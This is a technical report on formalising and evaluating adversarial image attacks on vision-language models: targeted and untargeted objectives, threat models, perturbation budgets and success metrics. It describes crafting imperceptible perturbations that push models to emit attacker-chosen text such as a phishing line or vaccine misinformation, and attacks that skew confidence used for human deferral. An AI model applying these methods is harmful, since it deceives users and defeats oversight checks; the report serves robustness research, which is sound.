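# Formalising adversarial attacks on vision-language models: targeted and untargeted objectives under a perturbation budget

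## The models and the optimisation problem

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text and either scores how well they match or writes text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the image or the text that makes the output wrong or produces an output the attacker chose. To test a model with these attacks, researchers limit the size of the change, search the allowed changes for the most damaging one, and count how often the model fails. The count depends heavily on what they search for and how, so a robustness figure means little unless they state the search as an optimisation problem.

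### Models that match images with texts

CLIP is the standard example of a model that scores image–text pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. It has two networks, a vision encoder φ that turns an image into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder ψ that turns a text into an embedding of the same length. CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each training step takes a batch of N image–text pairs and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones.

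Nobody trained CLIP to sort images into a fixed list of classes, but it makes a good classifier all the same. For K classes, write K short texts $t_1, \dots, t_K$, such as "A photo of a dog", and pick the one whose embedding lies closest in angle to that of the image $x$:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k} \; \cos(\varphi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

Dividing the cosines by a small constant τ, the temperature, and normalising them gives probabilities:

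$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(\varphi(x), \psi(t_k))/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\cos(\varphi(x), \psi(t_j))/\tau)}$$

The temperature matters to an attacker. Radford and colleagues let training choose it but capped the scaling at a factor of 100. At that cap, a class with cosine 0.25 gets about 20 times the probability of a class with cosine 0.22, so a slight turn of the image embedding can reverse a confident decision. The "A photo of a" template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, so a test of CLIP has to state its texts as well as its images. Once the texts are fixed, the vision encoder alone defines the classifier, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP*. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still gives the classification rule in the same form.

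### Models that write text

Models that generate text have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The usual encoder, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes it, cuts the image into small squares, for example of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that update each vector using all the others. The output is a sequence of patch tokens, one per square. CLIP's encoders of this type also produce a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, and the classifier above uses only the class token.

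The connector makes the patch tokens usable for the language model. In LLaVA, the open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector is one learned matrix, which turns each patch token into a vector of the same length as the vectors that stand for words. The resulting vectors then go into the language model's context like any other token embedding, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL. OpenFlamingo, another open model, instead has extra layers inside its language model that look up information in the image features as it generates text.

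Developers often reuse the same encoder in this design, which matters to an attacker. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma et al., 2025) lists seven open models that researchers commonly attack, of which four use a ViT-L/14 encoder and three use ViT-g/14. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also reuse the weights of CLIP's published encoder and keep them frozen, so anyone can download that part of the model and compute gradients through it.

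Newer models weaken this shortcut somewhat. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, but the developers started from a public encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained it further with the other parts, so the public version is no longer identical to the encoder inside the model. Qwen3-VL also sends features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so a loss computed only on the encoder's final output misses part of what the language model receives.

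The language model itself writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given an image $x$ and a prompt $p$, the probability of a whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

$$P(y \mid x, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so one takes the logarithm and flips the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood:

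$$L(x, p; y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Suppose the caption is "red bus", each word is one token, and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and then "bus" a probability of 0.5. The caption has probability 0.4, and its negative log-likelihood is 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916. This value would be 0 if the caption were certain, and it grows as the caption becomes less likely. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) explains that developers train these models by lowering this quantity on correct answers. An attacker can use the same formula and gradient methods to adjust the image instead of the model's weights.

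### Where the problem comes from

The method is older than these models and comes from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images that look unchanged to a person but that a classifier gets wrong. Their formal problem was to find the smallest perturbation $r$, in Euclidean length, for which the classifier $f$ gives a chosen label $l$:

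$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The condition $f(x+r) = l$ is either true or false, so it provides no gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the classifier's loss for label $l$, added a penalty on the size of $r$, and tuned the penalty's weight until they found a perturbation that produced the label. In one set of altered photographs, the classifier AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich".

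Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead fixed the largest change ε to any pixel value and asked how far a perturbation within that limit could push the model's output. For a linear score, the largest shift is exactly $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of their weights. It is reached by moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 1/255 (one brightness step in an ordinary image file) and $m$ = 0.01, the score moves by about 5.9. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. For neural networks, they replaced the sign of the weights with the sign of the loss gradient and took one step. This attack works whether or not near-linearity is why neural networks are vulnerable, which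 remains an open question. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, collect several objections to that explanation.

The general form came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They defined a set $S$ of allowed perturbations and wrote the attack as maximising the loss over it. Earlier attacks then became different ways of solving one problem, some better than others. The step of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single-step solver, and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps, returning to $S$ after each. Mądry and colleagues also put the attack inside training, choosing the weights θ that do best against the worst perturbation:

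$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Szegedy's formulation measures the size of the smallest change that fools the model for each image, whereas Mądry's measures the model's failure rate under a perturbation budget chosen in advance. Work on vision-language models has largely kept Mądry's formulation.

### The problem for an image and a prompt

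Let $x$ be the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $p$ the prompt. The attacker changes them by $\delta_x$ and $\delta_p$, and $S$ is the set of pairs $(\delta_x, \delta_p)$ that the test allows. Let $y$ be the reference answer, meaning the correct caption or answer, and $\hat{y}$ the target text, the output the attacker wants. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the output becomes wrong in any way, pushes the model away from the reference answer:

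$$\max_{(\delta_x, \delta_p) \in S} L(x + \delta_x, \; p \oplus \delta_p; \; y)$$

A targeted attack, which succeeds only if the output matches the target text, pulls the model towards it:

$$\min_{(\delta_x, \delta_p) \in S} L(x + \delta_x, \; p \oplus \delta_p; \; \hat{y})$$

The sign ⊕ means that the edits $\delta_p$ are applied to the prompt. Dai and colleagues use an ordinary plus sign and a norm limit for both inputs, which is simpler but obscures a difference between images and text. A pixel can become 1/255 brighter, but a word cannot change by such a small amount, so a limit on text has to count edits or measure the change in meaning. In many tests the prompt is unchanged, so $\delta_p$ is not needed.

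The same two formulas also apply to CLIP, where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are classes, $p$ is the list of class texts, and $L$ can be the negative logarithm of $P(k \mid x)$ for the relevant class.

The set $S$ must define which inputs the attacker may change and by how much. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo using prompts that contained four example images and the image to be captioned. Their target text was "Please reset your password", and they could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. The model produced the target 53% of the time when they could alter only the image to be captioned, and 86% of the time when they could also alter the examples.

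### Why the two forms are not mirror images

Zhang and colleagues write that targeted and untargeted attacks can be "easily interchanged by modifying the objective function". This is true of the code, where making an untargeted attack targeted means changing the sign of the loss and replacing $y$ with $\hat{y}$. Both changes are needed, because changing only the sign would minimise the loss on the reference answer and make the model more confident in the correct answer. However, the remark is misleading about what a test measures.

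*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) suggests treating every attack as targeted at a set of acceptable outputs. The set contains one output for a targeted attack and every output except the reference for an untargeted attack. For a classifier with two classes, the sets are the same size and the two forms are mirror images. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the sets have 1 and 999 members. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 3 × 10²³ five-token texts, and the untargeted loss rules out one of them.

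The product of probabilities widens the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks, because changing one token is enough to spoil a text, while producing a chosen text requires the model to pick every target token in turn. In the "red bus" example, an untargeted attack can lower the probability of "red" from 0.8 to 0.01 and leave "bus" unchanged. The loss rises from 0.92 to 5.30, and in practice the caption will open with some other word. Now suppose the target is "blue car", with a probability of 0.02 for "blue" and then 0.3 for "car". Raising "car" to 1 lowers the loss from 5.12 to 3.91, but the model still starts with "red".

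Schlarmann and Hein ran both untargeted and targeted attacks on the same model with the same budget, 1/255, on 100 photographs. They scored the untargeted attack with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Without an attack, the model scores 84 on a larger sample, and human captions shuffled among the wrong images score about 3. For the targeted attack, they counted how often the exact target appeared in the output.

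| Solver steps | Untargeted: CIDEr score | Targeted: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

After ten steps, the untargeted attack had cut caption quality roughly in half, while the targeted attack had not succeeded once. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because CIDEr can fall gradually but a targeted attack counts only if the output matches exactly. Even so, a tester who stopped at ten steps would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe from targeted attacks. Success also depended on the target text: with 500 steps and no example images, "Please reset your password" succeeded on 52% of images, and the longer "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" on 4%.

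If the target text is wrong for the image, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the best untargeted attack over the same set $S$ succeeds at least as often as the best targeted one. A low targeted success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model answers correctly under attack. However, the untargeted loss excludes only one wording of the correct answer, so the model may still give a correct paraphrase such as "scarlet bus".

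### What a complete specification states

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by knowledge, goals and capabilities, which correspond to access, goal and limits in the table below. Repeating a test also requires the loss, the solver and the success criterion, which is the yes-or-no test or score used to decide whether the attack worked. The right-hand column gives the details of Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted captioning test, in the version without example images.

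| Choice | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Untargeted or targeted, and the text $y$ or $\hat{y}$ | Untargeted; $y$ is one human caption of the image |
| Access | Which gradients and outputs the attacker can obtain | White-box: all weights of OpenFlamingo |
| Limits | Which inputs may change, and how far | Image only; each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 4/255 |
| Loss | The quantity the solver raises or lowers | Negative log-likelihood of $y$ |
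| Solver | The algorithm and its number of steps | APGD, a variant of PGD, with 500 steps |
| Success criterion | The test or score applied to the output | CIDEr score on 1,000 images |

In this report, white-box means that the attacker can compute gradients through the whole model, grey-box through part of it, and black-box through none of it. Usage varies between papers, so the label alone does not specify the attacker's access. Zhang and colleagues call an attacker who can only send queries and read the replies grey-box, while Dai and colleagues call the same attacker black-box.

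The loss and the success criterion need separate entries because a higher loss does not always mean a successful attack, even in this careful test. The loss uses one human caption, while CIDEr compares the output with several, so an attack can raise the loss by moving the model to another person's correct caption while barely lowering the CIDEr score.

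## Stating the attacker's goal and measuring success

Each test should have a threat model, which describes one plausible attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker wants the model to output a chosen text, sees only the model's replies, and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 but cannot change the prompt.

### Who attacks, and with what access

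The perturbation limit ε depends on who is attacking whom. Schlarmann and Hein consider a third party who alters an image that an honest user later shows to a model. Because the user must not notice the change, Schlarmann and Hein allow each pixel value to change by only 1/255 or 4/255. They contrast this with users who attack their own session, for whom other researchers had allowed 16/255 or more, or set no limit. A small ε makes these attacks comparable between models, but it does not reflect what such users can do, because they have nobody to hide the change from.

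A user attacking their own session also writes the prompt and can fit the image to its exact wording, whereas a third party does not know what the honest user will ask. For a third party, $\delta_p$ is therefore empty and the image has to work with many prompts. In *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), for example, the attacker controls only the pixels, and the user asks something harmless such as "describe this image". However, *VisInject* allows perturbations of up to 16/255, the size Schlarmann and Hein associate with users attacking their own session. A third-party test at that limit should also show that people overlook the change.

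Access is easy to misreport because "black-box" covers two different attackers. One sends queries to the tested model and adapts the image to the replies. The other computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and tries it on the tested model once. A specification should therefore include the number of queries and which weights the surrogate shares with the tested model. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, call their attack black-box, but for the open models their surrogate contains the same pretrained vision encoder as the tested model, which makes the attack closer to grey-box by the definitions given earlier.

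### Goals from loose to strict

Let $z$ be the model's output under attack and $A$ the set of outputs the attacker would accept. The attack succeeds when $z \in A$, and the usual goals differ only in the choice of $A$.

| Goal | Acceptable outputs $A$ |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | All texts that do not answer the prompt correctly |
| A worse task score | All texts with a score $s(z) \le c$, for a chosen cut-off $c$ |
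| One wrong answer, the rest preserved | All pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ where $z_1$ is the false answer to one question and $z_2$ the correct answer to another |
| A chosen meaning | All texts that mean the same as the target text $\hat{y}$ |
| An exact string | All texts that contain $\hat{y}$ word for word |

If the target text is false for the image, the exact-string set lies roughly inside the chosen-meaning set, which lies inside the set of wrong answers. The other two goals do not fit neatly into this nesting. A task score can fall while the answer stays correct, and testers usually report only the average score over many images. If the average drops by half, the attack may have ruined half the captions or made all of them somewhat worse.

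Liu and Lao's results show how much the attack success rate depends on the choice of $A$. They computed perturbations for seven target phrases and collected 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean image and one to the altered image. By an automatic text comparison, 66.4% of the answers changed noticeably. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the target, 19 contained at least a close variant, such as "account number" for "card number", and 2 (0.030%) contained the phrase itself.

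Their method partly explains the size of that gap. They first computed an image for the target phrase, then used a second network to turn it into a perturbation for ordinary photographs, and they suspect that specific words get lost in this step. Schlarmann and Hein optimised the perturbation directly and got an exact target on about half their images at 1/255. The 66.4% is also an average over very different models. BLIP-2's answer never changed in 2,205 pairs, while the other three models' answers changed almost every time.

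Testing whether an attack changes one answer and preserves the rest requires at least two questions per image. Cao and colleagues used 1,065 images, each with one question to falsify and one about an unrelated part of the picture, and kept only cases where every tested model had answered both correctly before the attack. On BLIP-2, an older attack called Chain of Attack produced the false answer 81.7% of the time, and the model still answered the unrelated question correctly 60.9% of the time. Their own method produced the false answer about as often (83.3%), but the model answered the unrelated question correctly 85.2% of the time, a difference that the success rate alone would not show.

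The goal requires both conditions to hold on the same image, so even these two rates do not measure it. If the rates are $a$ and $b$, the joint rate lies between $a + b - 1$ and the smaller of the two. The joint rate is therefore between 43% and 61% for Chain of Attack and between 68% and 83% for the newer method. A tester with the individual outputs can count the joint successes directly.

Some goals require the answer to stay the same. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed images by at most 8/255 to alter the model's confidence while keeping its answer identical to the last byte. Deployed systems may use this confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or pass it to a person. The researchers measured how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Across twelve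 combinations of model and benchmark, the median over seven ways of reading confidence was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack. It fell to 0.09 or less when the attacker knew which answers were correct. Checking only the answers would have shown no effect. The attacker's access also mattered. A confidence check in a separate model held up when the attacker had no access to that model, weakened when the attacker could query it, and collapsed when the attacker had its gradients.

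For models that score image–text matches, $A$ is a set of rankings. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a targeted attack on image search succeeds if the altered image appears first, or among the first five, for the target text. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful when a correct match drops out of the top $k$ results. It counts only matches that were correct before the attack, so the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the figure.

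### One image, many prompts or many images

The objectives so far fit a perturbation to one image and one prompt. An attacker who does not know the prompt can minimise the average loss over a distribution $P$ of likely prompts:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P} \big[ L(x + \delta, \, p; \, \hat{y}) \big]$$

In the untargeted version the attacker maximises the loss, and the reference answer changes with the question. A universal perturbation is a single δ for many images. With a distribution $D$ of images, prompts and reference answers, its untargeted form is:

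$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, p, y) \sim D} \big[ L(x + \delta, \, p; \, y) \big]$$

Here $S$ limits the size of δ, and the tester clips each sum $x + \delta$ to valid pixel values.

Attackers estimate these averages from samples. Liu and Lao draw one of 60 questions at each step. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) average over 200,000 training photographs in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*. Their loss uses only the vision encoder, so they need no prompts. A single perturbation of at most 16/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, from 80.0% to 0.3%.

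The prompts or images in the test should differ from those used to compute δ. Kim and colleagues tested captioning on 5,000 photographs from a separate validation set. Liu and Lao's 15 test questions all come from the 60 they optimised on, so their results do not show whether the perturbation still works when the wording is new.

A universal attack is also weaker by construction, because it must use the same δ everywhere:

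$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x + \delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta_x \in S} L(x + \delta_x)\Big]$$

If a universal perturbation fails, a perturbation made for each image may still succeed.

Averaging over prompts also doesn't specify how many prompts the attack must succeed on. Suppose that, for every image, the perturbation succeeds on nine of ten prompts. The success rate is 90% averaged over prompts, but 0% if an image counts only when all ten succeed. An attacker who needs all ten would solve a min–max problem, optimising against the hardest prompt instead of the average.

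### Measuring how wrong an output is

CIDEr counts the word sequences that a caption shares with the human captions and gives more weight to rare sequences. Its minimum is 0, but it has no fixed maximum and can exceed 100, so a score is hard to interpret without a reference point. Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 captions among their images 100 times and got an average score of 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Fluent captions that have nothing to do with their images therefore score about 3, because they still share some phrases with the human captions.

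With this floor, one can express the damage as a share of what the model had to lose:

$$\text{damage} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{attacked}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 without an attack and 9.59 under an attack of 1/255, so it lost 92% of the usable range. At 4/255 it scored 1.69, which is below the floor, so the formula gives 102%. The captions were already unrelated to the images, and some had degenerated into repetition ("spider web spider web"), so lowering the score further makes the text stranger without making it more wrong.

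CIDEr also penalises correct captions with unusual wording, so a lower score does not prove an error. Schlarmann and Hein point out that it is no use for targeted attacks because of its rarity weights. A sequence's rarity weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of images to the number whose references contain that sequence. If the target text is the reference caption for every image, this weight is log 1, or zero, for every sequence in the target.

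Accuracy on visual question answering (VQA) can overstate or understate an attack's success. Benchmarks with ten human answers per question typically give an answer the credit min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of people who gave it. An answer worded differently from all ten gets no credit, so an attack that changes the model's reply from "bird" to "It is a bird" can count as a success. Ambiguous questions can have the opposite effect. In the VizWiz benchmark, Schlarmann and Hein often found "unanswerable" among the ten human answers, next to accurate ones, so a model that replies "unanswerable" because of the attack may still earn credit.

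The floor for accuracy depends on the type of question. Under Kim and colleagues' perturbation, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell to almost zero on open questions but only to between 50.1% and 51.6% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture. A model that always replies "no" gets about half of these right, so 50% means that the answers no longer depend on the image. Accuracy before the attack is just as important for interpreting the result. OpenFlamingo's accuracy on VizWiz fell from 17.9% to 3.1% with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Reporting only that 97% of answers were wrong under attack would overstate the attack's effect, because 82% were wrong already.

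### Measuring how close an output comes to the target

Exact containment checks whether the target text appears in the output word for word. Anyone can repeat the check, and it rarely gives a false positive, but it misses every paraphrase. It can also count text that would have appeared without the attack, for example when the target is a web address already visible in a screenshot. Comparing with the output for the clean image removes these cases. The check can also count an output that contains the target text but does not do what the attacker wanted, such as "I see no request to reset your password" when the target is "reset your password".

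BLEU-4 gives partial credit for outputs that reproduce part of the target. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the target, lowered if the output is shorter than the target. Schlarmann and Hein first cut each output to the target's length so that extra text would not reduce the score. For their longer target, about side effects after vaccination, the exact success rate at 1/255 was 4.0% and BLEU-4 was 10.0 out of 100. The attack therefore produced fragments of the target more often than the whole. BLEU-4 measures only shared wording, and without a smoothing correction it is zero whenever no four-word sequence matches, however close the meaning.

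To measure how close the output is in meaning to the target text, many researchers encode both with CLIP's text encoder and take the cosine similarity. A baseline is even more important for this score than for CIDEr. Zhao and colleagues found that descriptions of unaltered images had an average similarity of 0.39 to 0.46 with randomly chosen target captions, depending on the model. Their strongest attack on LLaVA raised the average by 0.15, from 0.39 to 0.54, which does not mean that the attack worked 54% of the time.

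Kim and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful if the embedding similarity between the model's outputs before and after the attack falls below a threshold. They also ran the model twice on the same unaltered image, which few tests do. At a threshold of 0.7 for captions, between 6.9% and 35.0% of these pairs counted as successful attacks because the models word their captions differently each time. The highest figure was for MiniGPT-4. One of the weaker attacks in their comparison met this criterion on 47.1% of images with that model, only 12 percentage points more than with no attack.

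### Language models as judges

Xie, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Attack*, criticise embedding scores for similar reasons. A rise from 40% to 45% similarity does not tell a reader whether any output came to resemble the target or whether the outputs merely moved away from the original. They therefore give a language model such as GPT-4 the original caption, the target text and the new output, and ask for one of three scores: 0 if the output still resembles the original, 0.5 if it resembles neither text, and 1 if it matches the target's main objects. The success rate over $N$ images is the average score:

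$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{JUDGE}(T_i, \, T_{\text{adv},i}, \, T_{\text{ref},i})$$

where $T$ is the original caption, $T_{\text{adv}}$ the output and $T_{\text{ref}}$ the target. Anyone reusing their printed prompt should correct it first, because its rule for a score of 1 compares the generated text with itself, apparently a slip for the target text.

Attacks can rank differently under the judge than under embedding similarity. Xie and colleagues compared two older attacks by Zhao and colleagues on the captioning model ViECap, one that matches the image to the target text and one that matches it to a picture generated from that text. The text-matching attack scored slightly higher on embedding similarity (77.0 against 75.4) but lower on the judge's average (69.3% against 76.6%).

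The half points make the average hard to interpret, though, because ten outputs that resemble neither text get the same average as five complete successes and five complete failures. Xie and colleagues also report the share of outputs that scored at least 0.5. If $a$ is the average and $f$ is this share, the share of complete successes is $2a - f$. For their attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 14.5% and $f$ is 28.4%, which leaves about 0.6%. This assumes that the column they label as targeted success follows their printed formula. In all their LLaVA results $f$ is close to twice $a$, as it would be if nearly every nonzero score were 0.5. On this reading, the attack often made LLaVA wrong but almost never produced the target.

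Cao and colleagues use the same judge but count only complete successes. They measured a 49.5% success rate for Chain of Attack on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Xie and colleagues had reported 12.3% for LLaVA-1.5 of the same size, even though they gave half points for partial successes. The two tests differ in several ways, but the surrogate probably explains much of the gap, since Cao and colleagues gave the attack the tested model's own vision encoder.

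Other papers have the judge score similarity from 0 to 1 and choose a cut-off for success. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) counts an attack as successful at 0.5 or above, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) at 0.3 or above. On the scale in *Beyond Random Starts*, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but otherwise differ, so the lower cut-off accepts quite loose matches. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, so readers can see how much a comparison depends on the cut-off.

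The choice of judge also matters. *Beyond Random Starts* used two judges to evaluate one improvement to an attack, and the mean score rose equally under both. But the more lenient judge already counted most outputs as successes at the 0.5 cut-off, so the improvement had fewer failures left to turn into successes.

To reduce this dependence, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced a keyword matching rate. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) uses human-chosen keywords and measures success at three thresholds, where the output matches at least 25%, 50% or all of them. The metric is only partly independent of a judge, since *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses a language model to decide whether the caption mentions or implies each keyword.

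How well automated judges agree with people depends on what the judges have to decide. The judge that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used to mark answers to questions about images agreed with blind human decisions on 99.0% of 300 items, but no attack had changed these answers. In *CamoDocs* (2026), which studies attacks on text-only models, three people per response decided whether the output conveyed the correct answer, and the judge agreed with the human verdicts 96.4% of the time. For attacks that try to draw out content a model should refuse, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges close to chance against 6,642 human labels, although people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

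The two high figures are for yes-or-no decisions about a known answer. Grading how close a caption comes to a target is a vaguer task, and attacked captions can be strange, so testers should have people label a sample of their own outputs. *When Background Matters* (2026) did something similar for medical images by having three medical interns compare outputs before and after the attack, using 30 cases for each type of scan. Liu and Lao's "human labeller" is another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its agreement with their judge on target content (kappa 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) shows that the two models apply the instructions similarly, but not that people would agree with them.

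### One caption under six measures

An example in *Chain of Attack* shows how much the results of these measures can differ. The model's output for the original image is "A gray and blue bird sitting on top of a birch tree". The target text is "A few guys playing beach volleyball in the sand". After the attack, the output is "A group of men playing volleyball on sand on the beach".

| Measure | Compared with | Result | Verdict on the attack |
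|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Original caption | Near the floor of about 3 | Untargeted success |
| VQA accuracy | The answer "bird" | 0 | Untargeted success |
| Exact containment | Target text | No | Targeted failure |
| BLEU-4 | Target text | 0 | Targeted failure |
| Embedding similarity | Target text | Probably about 0.9 | Targeted success at most cut-offs |
| Judge | Both texts | 1 | Complete targeted success |

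The judge's score is the published one. The CIDEr entry is an estimate because the exact value depends on the caption collection that sets the weights, but the two captions share only "a", "of" and "on", which carry little weight. The embedding entry is also an estimate, based on a similar paraphrase from the same paper, in which "Two young boys playing baseball on a field" and "A man and a boy playing baseball on a grass field" have a similarity of 0.936. BLEU-4 is exactly zero because the output and the target share no sequence of even two words.

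The attack failed if the attacker wanted this exact sentence, for example because other software will search for it, but it succeeded if the attacker wanted the user to believe that the picture shows beach volleyball. The tester has to decide which goal applies before running the attack, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the measure with the better result. Two of the zeros are also less informative than they seem. The original bird caption would also get a BLEU-4 of zero against the target, so BLEU-4 cannot distinguish a near-perfect paraphrase from an attack that did nothing. Under exact matching with "bird", the VQA score would be zero even for the correct caption "A bird in a tree".

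## Limiting the change to the image

A limit on the image needs a way to measure the size of a perturbation. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to one colour value of one pixel. Researchers use three measures, called norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter the whole image, but no single value by more than ε. An L2 limit caps the perturbation's Euclidean length, so the attacker can make small changes across the image or larger ones in a few places. The L0 norm counts the changed values, regardless of how much each one changes, so an L0 limit alone lets the attacker turn a few pixels from black to white. Papers on sparse attacks usually count pixels instead of values.

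An L∞ limit of 8/255 also limits the L2 length of the change. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if each changes by 8/255, the L2 length reaches its maximum of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. However, an L2 limit of 12.2 does not keep the change to each value within 8/255. It also allows a 7 × 7 square to go from black to white, which would be clearly visible.

L2 lengths also depend on the size of the image. *VEAttack* (2025), which attacks the vision encoder alone, reports an average L2 distance of 4.39 between clean and attacked images. That is a typical change of 2.9 brightness steps (1/255 each) per value at 224 × 224, but 1.9 steps at 336 × 336. Most work on vision-language models uses an L∞ limit, which means the same at any resolution and is easy to enforce value by value.

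### Three ways to write the problem

The formulas given earlier fix ε and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. Szegedy's original problem instead looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. With $z$ for the model's output and $A$ for the outputs the attacker accepts, it becomes:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z(x+\delta, p) \in A, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

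The third version has no fixed limit and, like Szegedy's solver, penalises size with a weight $c$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, p; \hat{y}) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

A fixed ε suits a test whose threat model already sets its value, or a comparison of several models under the same conditions. However, the ranking of the models can depend on ε. For example, if the smallest successful perturbations for four images are 1, 3, 6 and 12 brightness steps, the model's failure rate is 25% at 1/255, 50% at 4/255, 75% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. A second model that fails on all four images at 3 steps has a failure rate of 0% at 1/255 and 100% at 4/255, so it ranks above the first model at 1/255 and well below it at 4/255.

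Finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives the whole curve, which is useful when the threat model gives no reason to choose a particular ε, but it takes more computation. A tester can use binary search, running an attack at a fixed ε and halving the remaining range after each run. If an attack succeeds at 16 steps, four more runs per image find the smallest whole number of steps that works. The result is only an upper bound, because a better solver might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

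Any δ that minimises the penalised loss also solves a fixed-ε problem, with ε equal to the L2 length of δ. A perturbation of the same or smaller length with a lower $L$ would also have a lower penalised loss, so none can exist. The tester does not choose this ε, and it differs from image to image, so a success rate from the penalty version means little without the sizes of the perturbations.

Penalties are more useful for discouraging visible patterns that a norm does not capture, and attackers can combine them with a hard limit. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only pixels on two crossing lines, caps each change at 0.25, and penalises large changes and jumps between neighbouring pixels along the lines. These penalties don't alter which images the attacker may submit, but they make the solver trade some attack strength for smoothness, so a test of worst-case robustness within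 a hard limit should leave them out.

### Units, preprocessing and file formats

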